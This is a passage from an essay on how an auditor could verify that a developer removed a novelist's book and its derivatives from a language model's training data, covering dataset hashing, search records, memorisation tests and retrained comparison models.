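An auditor would therefore have to start with the data. The developer could record a hash of the whole dataset before training, so that it couldn't swap in a cleaner one later without being noticed. The auditor would have to watch the training or control the machines to confirm that the model was trained on that dataset, since a log alone can be forged. The auditor would also have to inspect the fine-tuning data, the starting weights and any older model that wrote training examples.

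Next, the auditor would need a record of the search showing which texts the developer searched for, the methods and thresholds it used, how many documents the search flagged, and who decided about the doubtful ones. The record should list the plot summary and the fan fiction, and the reasons for keeping or deleting them, so that the novelist can object. If the developer tests its search with planted derivatives, the auditor should choose them, so that the developer can't tune the search to find them.

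Tests on the model would come last, and they should be specific to this novel. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues note in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* that most studies estimate average memorisation over random samples, while copyright is about particular works. The novelist can't tell from a developer's report of very low average memorisation whether the model has memorised her book.

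Finding no trace of the novel can be stronger evidence that it is gone if the auditor also tests a retrained comparison model. If the developer used unlearning, the comparison is a model retrained on the scrubbed data. If the developer scrubbed the data and retrained, a model trained with the novel and its derivatives left in is more useful, because it shows whether the tests would have detected them. Suppose the auditor initially thinks there is a 50% chance that some of the novel's text is still in the data, and the tests never raise a false alarm. If the tests detect the novel in only 20% of models trained on it, a clean result lowers that chance to 44%. If they detect it in 95%, a clean result lowers it to about 5%.

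Training a second full-sized model for one novelist would cost far too much. A developer could train smaller pairs and test many books at once, as Hubble did, but larger models memorise more, so a small pair might not show what the full model has learned. And if the auditor adds back only the pirated copy, the tests may prove good at finding verbatim text but still miss what the new model learned about Ishbel from a study guide.
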